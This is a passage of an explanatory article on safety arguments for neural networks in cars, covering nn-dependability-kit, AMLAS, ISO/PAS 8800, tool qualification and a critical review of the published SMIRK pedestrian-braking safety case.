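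A small diamond in the diagram marks a part that still needs work. Goals with no evidence are easy to spot, but the evidence itself is hard to judge because a haze test on ten images looks the same as one on 10,000.

### The argument behind nn-dependability-kit

The top goal in the toolkit's diagram is that the neural network functions correctly. Cheng and colleagues assume that the hardware and software have no faults, then split the goal into four subgoals, one for each phase of the network's life cycle.

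| Phase | Claim | Support from the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct | No tool |
| Data preparation | The data covers all operating scenarios | Scenario k-projection coverage and suggested new scenes |
| Training and validation | Engineers understand the network's decisions | Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity |
| Testing | The network works on new images | Ordinary performance scores |
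| Testing | It withstands known disturbances | Perturbation loss |
| Testing | It obeys a formal specification | Formal verification |
| Operation | The car gets a warning when the training data doesn't support a decision | Activation pattern monitor |

The training goal also covers the rate of correct answers, overall and in each scenario. The claim about formal verification depends on the further assumption that someone can write the desired behaviour as a formal property.

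Some of these results are much weaker than the claims they support. In the A9 motorway example, nine images can reach 100% pair coverage, but they show only nine of the 72 scenarios. The diagram also pairs claims with tools instead of measured results. A team would have to replace "perturbation loss" with a figure and explain why that figure is low enough. Even a network that functions correctly is only one part of a safe car. Cheng and colleagues say the diagram may be incomplete and offer it as a starting point to extend.

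### The stop-sign argument in five fragments

Hawkins builds the argument for the stop-sign detector in five fragments, adding one after each step of the work. The fragments follow the order of the first five stages of AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The table pairs the main claim at each stage with the evidence in the use case.

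| Fragment | Claim at the matching AMLAS stage | Evidence or context in the use case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | Vehicle safety analysis, system description, ODD |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements | Justification of the threshold for mean average precision (mAP) |
| 3. Data | The data is good enough for training and verification | Checks of the five data requirements |
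| 4. Training | The team chose and trained the network appropriately | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The finished network meets its requirements on new images | Verification results, including the haze result |

The fourth fragment relies partly on evidence from another vehicle, an autonomous truck. The team retrained the truck's network because the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. This saves computing time, but the argument must then also cover the data that network was first trained on. If that data included any of the verification images, for example, the final test would no longer be independent.

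The team trained many candidate networks and selected a "Pareto optimal" one, meaning no other candidate had both fewer misses and fewer false detections. Several networks can meet this condition, so someone still has to decide how many false detections are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Hawkins asks the team to record the reasons for its choice in the development log.

The use case has no fragment for deployment, the sixth stage of AMLAS. This stage covers tests of the component inside the whole system, checks during operation and the response to wrong outputs. Closed-loop simulation and runtime monitors would be part of the argument at this stage. Hawkins describes the five fragments as the complete argument for the component, but under AMLAS they cover only the component's development.

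### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The use case illustrates ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), whose text is more general. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for the document to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. The document concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. It therefore sets no maximum miss rate, minimum coverage or required number of test images.

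Four of its clauses matter most for the tools:

- Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, including its context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and the evaluation of the finished argument. An annex gives an example structure.
- Clause 12 covers verification and validation. As Hawkins summarises it, teams must test AI components both alone and in the integrated AI system, and every component test needs a pass or fail criterion. They must also look for unintended behaviour and confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements inside the larger vehicle system.
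- Clause 14 covers operation, including data collection from cars in use, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and approval of retrained networks.
- Clause 15 covers confidence in the software used to develop, train and check the network.

Engineers should start drafting the safety argument early. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with constructing the argument and defining the safety requirements. The team can then find out what evidence it needs, for example photographs of heavy rain, while it still has time to collect it.

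ISO has classed ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. It has also abandoned two preliminary projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2. Judging by their numbers, ISO seems to have planned to split the document into parts, but there is no reason on record for dropping them. The revision could cover language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a GSN argument about delayed steering and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

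ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of hazards to standards for the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address for the complete product, but doesn't set a minimum level of safety either. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, but it gives more detailed guidance than these documents, including ready-made GSN patterns and a list of 34 documents and data sets to produce.

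The ISO documents a team needs depend on the function. A stop-sign detector needs ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the first two to a network that estimates a battery's charge, but leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

### How much to trust the tools

A bug in a verifier or a coverage program can make a bad network look good. Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a procedure for such tools, based on two questions. Could an error in the tool introduce a fault into the car's system, or let an existing fault through unnoticed? And if so, how likely is it that the team would prevent or detect the tool's error? The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

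| Could the tool introduce or miss a fault? | Confidence that the team would prevent or detect the tool's error | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) in ISO 26262 means that the tool needs more evidence. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how the developers built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development according to a safety standard. At TCL3, it recommends the last two most strongly for the most safety-critical functions.

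A tool's confidence level (TCL) depends on how a team uses it. If nn-dependability-kit suggests a useless scene to photograph, the team wastes a trip, but a separate coverage calculation still shows the gap. If a verifier wrongly reports a proof and the team has no other check, an unsafe network can pass, so the verifier is at TCL3. If an independent program checks every proof, the verifier could move to TCL1, although the checker would need qualification. A second verifier gives less protection because it may produce the same error.

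Most of the four methods would be hard to apply to research verifiers, because their developers rarely follow a safety standard and experience with one version doesn't carry over to the next. The remaining method is validation, and problems with known answers are well suited to it. The 2026 competition results also help, though even the winning verifier was penalised for a wrong answer.

The same rules apply to Vibecheck, the verifier that two researchers built with an AI coding agent. An assessor may find it hard to judge how an AI agent developed a program, but can still run the program on problems with known answers.

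ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI, such as the generative AI the stop-sign team used to add rain and glare to its images. These generators also need scrutiny, because the tests can miss a fault if the artificial rain is too easy to see through.

### Weak links in the argument

Pieces of evidence can look independent but share a cause of error. In the stop-sign case, the team added synthetic weather to both the development data and the verification data. Suppose three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a weakness. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the weakness appears only in real rain and all three checks use the same artificial rain, they may all miss it every time. A team can reduce this risk by collecting some verification data on different roads with a different vehicle, and by testing separately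 on real photographs.

A proof may also concern a different network from the one in the car. AMLAS requires evidence that the model used for verification represents the trained network well enough, but does not develop this part of the argument. The gap matters for studies like the one by Ghalan and colleagues, who verified small networks trained to imitate a larger one.

The difference between the two networks counts twice because they can differ on both the clear image and the hazy one. Suppose a verifier proves that haze changes the small network's steering by at most 0.5 degrees, and the two networks never differ by more than 0.2 degrees on the same image. The larger network's steering could then change by as much as 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9 degrees, which exceeds the 0.84 degrees allowed in the steering study. Testing a thousand images also doesn't prove that the 0.2-degree limit holds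 for all images. The simplest solution is to put the small network in the car, if it drives well enough.

Assumptions need no evidence in a GSN diagram, so a team can forget to check them. For example, AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements allocated to the network are correct, and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. If nobody writes that part, the component's argument can be complete while its requirements are wrong. The same applies to the toolkit's assumption that the hardware has no faults. For assumptions about the surroundings, Hawkins and colleagues require checks during operation. In their example, a pedestrian detector is assumed to operate only in daylight, so the car measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

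Retraining creates another gap in the safety argument because it changes the network's weights. Proofs, perturbation results and test drives done with the old weights don't show how the new network behaves, and a monitor needs new activation patterns and thresholds. The analysis of braking distances and the labels on old images remain valid. AMLAS requires teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A carmaker that retrains every month therefore needs tests it can repeat every month, which favours automated simulation over a proof that takes weeks to compute.

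### SMIRK, a complete public case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety arguments. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS and produced all 34 of its items, and the code and data are public.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, a "safety cage" tries to reject objects that don't resemble the training data. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the image of the object. The cage treats the object as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor. It also applies a few simple rules, such as "pedestrians don't fly".

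The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a simple country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose testing over formal verification because they considered verification methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. Engineers from a company other than the one that led development tested the network on 208,884 images of characters and shapes that were not in its training data.

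| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety cage brings false detections below the limit but makes misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as frequent. The team's hazard analysis partly supports this trade-off. A driver can still brake when SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if the car brakes suddenly for no reason. A car without an attentive driver would need a different balance between false detections and misses.

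Borg and colleagues' published data casts doubt on whether SMIRK meets two of its requirements, although they conclude that it meets them all. As written, the last requirement permits two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, SMIRK has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% limit.

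The other problem concerns road workers. The cage rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, all of them within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 (92%) show the only man in the verification data, a construction worker. The development data contains no construction workers, so the cage probably treated his clothing as unfamiliar. Every character went through the same scenarios, so there should be about 29,000 images of him within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of those, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker.

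Once the cage rejects an object, it ignores that object in all later frames, so a single wrong rejection can have lasting effects. The simulated drives didn't reveal this problem. They included the worker in four scenarios, each run twice with slightly different numbers. If each drive had a 9% chance of a wrong rejection, all eight would still succeed 47% of the time.

In the 25 main pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK always braked as soon as it could, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. Both runs counted as passes because the tests required only that the car start braking. In one, it slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. Borg and colleagues don't explain why braking had so little effect. The car and pedestrian would have taken about a second to meet, and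 one second of hard braking normally slows a car by at least 25 km/h.

The researchers acknowledge several limits of the simulator. Its roads are empty except for what the team adds, so the objects SMIRK had to ignore were plain shapes such as cones and cubes. The team's experience also suggests why such safety cases are rare. The companies involved feared liability and were reluctant to be named, so the researchers removed most details of who had done what.

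### Reported industrial use of nn-dependability-kit

Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of the toolkit improved Audi's highway driving component for level 3 cars. They published no error rates from before or after, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Sahu and colleagues give figures for two projects outside driving. The teams selected metrics in discussions with the developers rather than by following the toolkit's GSN diagram. At Ubotica, which built a network to detect diabetic eye disease, neuron coverage fell in the later stages of training, which suggested that the network had more neurons than it needed. The developers removed 74% of the network. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and the network took less than half as long to process each image.

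The toolkit's monitor caught few of the Ubotica network's errors. At its strictest setting, it raised 27 alarms on 3,483 images, and nine of those alarms were for images the network got wrong. The network got 784 images wrong in total, so the monitor caught about 1% of its errors. Nearly all the wrong answers came with activation patterns that also occurred in training.

ISSD, a Turkish company, used the toolkit while developing a camera system for road tunnels. In 32 minutes of test video, the new system found all 97 stationary vehicles and all 186 pedestrians, while the old one missed 19 vehicles and 6 pedestrians. But the old system didn't use neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show what the toolkit contributed. In perturbation tests, noise and weather effects reduced the standard network's confidence by 95% on average, and retraining on noisy images reduced that loss only to between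 92% and 94.5%.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety argument choose its evidence, and they usually want their system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this encourages confirmation bias, because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that their work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

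SMIRK shows that this can happen without bad faith. The team held formal inspections, used independent testers and published its data, yet still reported that the system met all its requirements. Someone whose job was to disprove that conclusion would probably have compared the limits in the two documents and checked every type of pedestrian.

Defenders of safety arguments reply that bias affects any safety assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to attack. An outsider can find the problems in SMIRK only because Borg and colleagues published the whole case. Defenders have also changed the methods. The 2021 GSN standard lets reviewers add challenges to the diagram. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the team must record and resolve possible objections, called defeaters. For SMIRK, one defeater might be "the safety cage rejects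 people in unfamiliar clothing". The team would have to disprove it with evidence, fix the system or justify accepting the risk.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to automated driving and warns that filling in argument templates by hand may be impractical for large systems with many learned components. This concern is serious, since even SMIRK's tiny ODD led to a long safety case.

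Other researchers try to calculate a numerical confidence in the top claim from the confidence in each piece of evidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough to operate.
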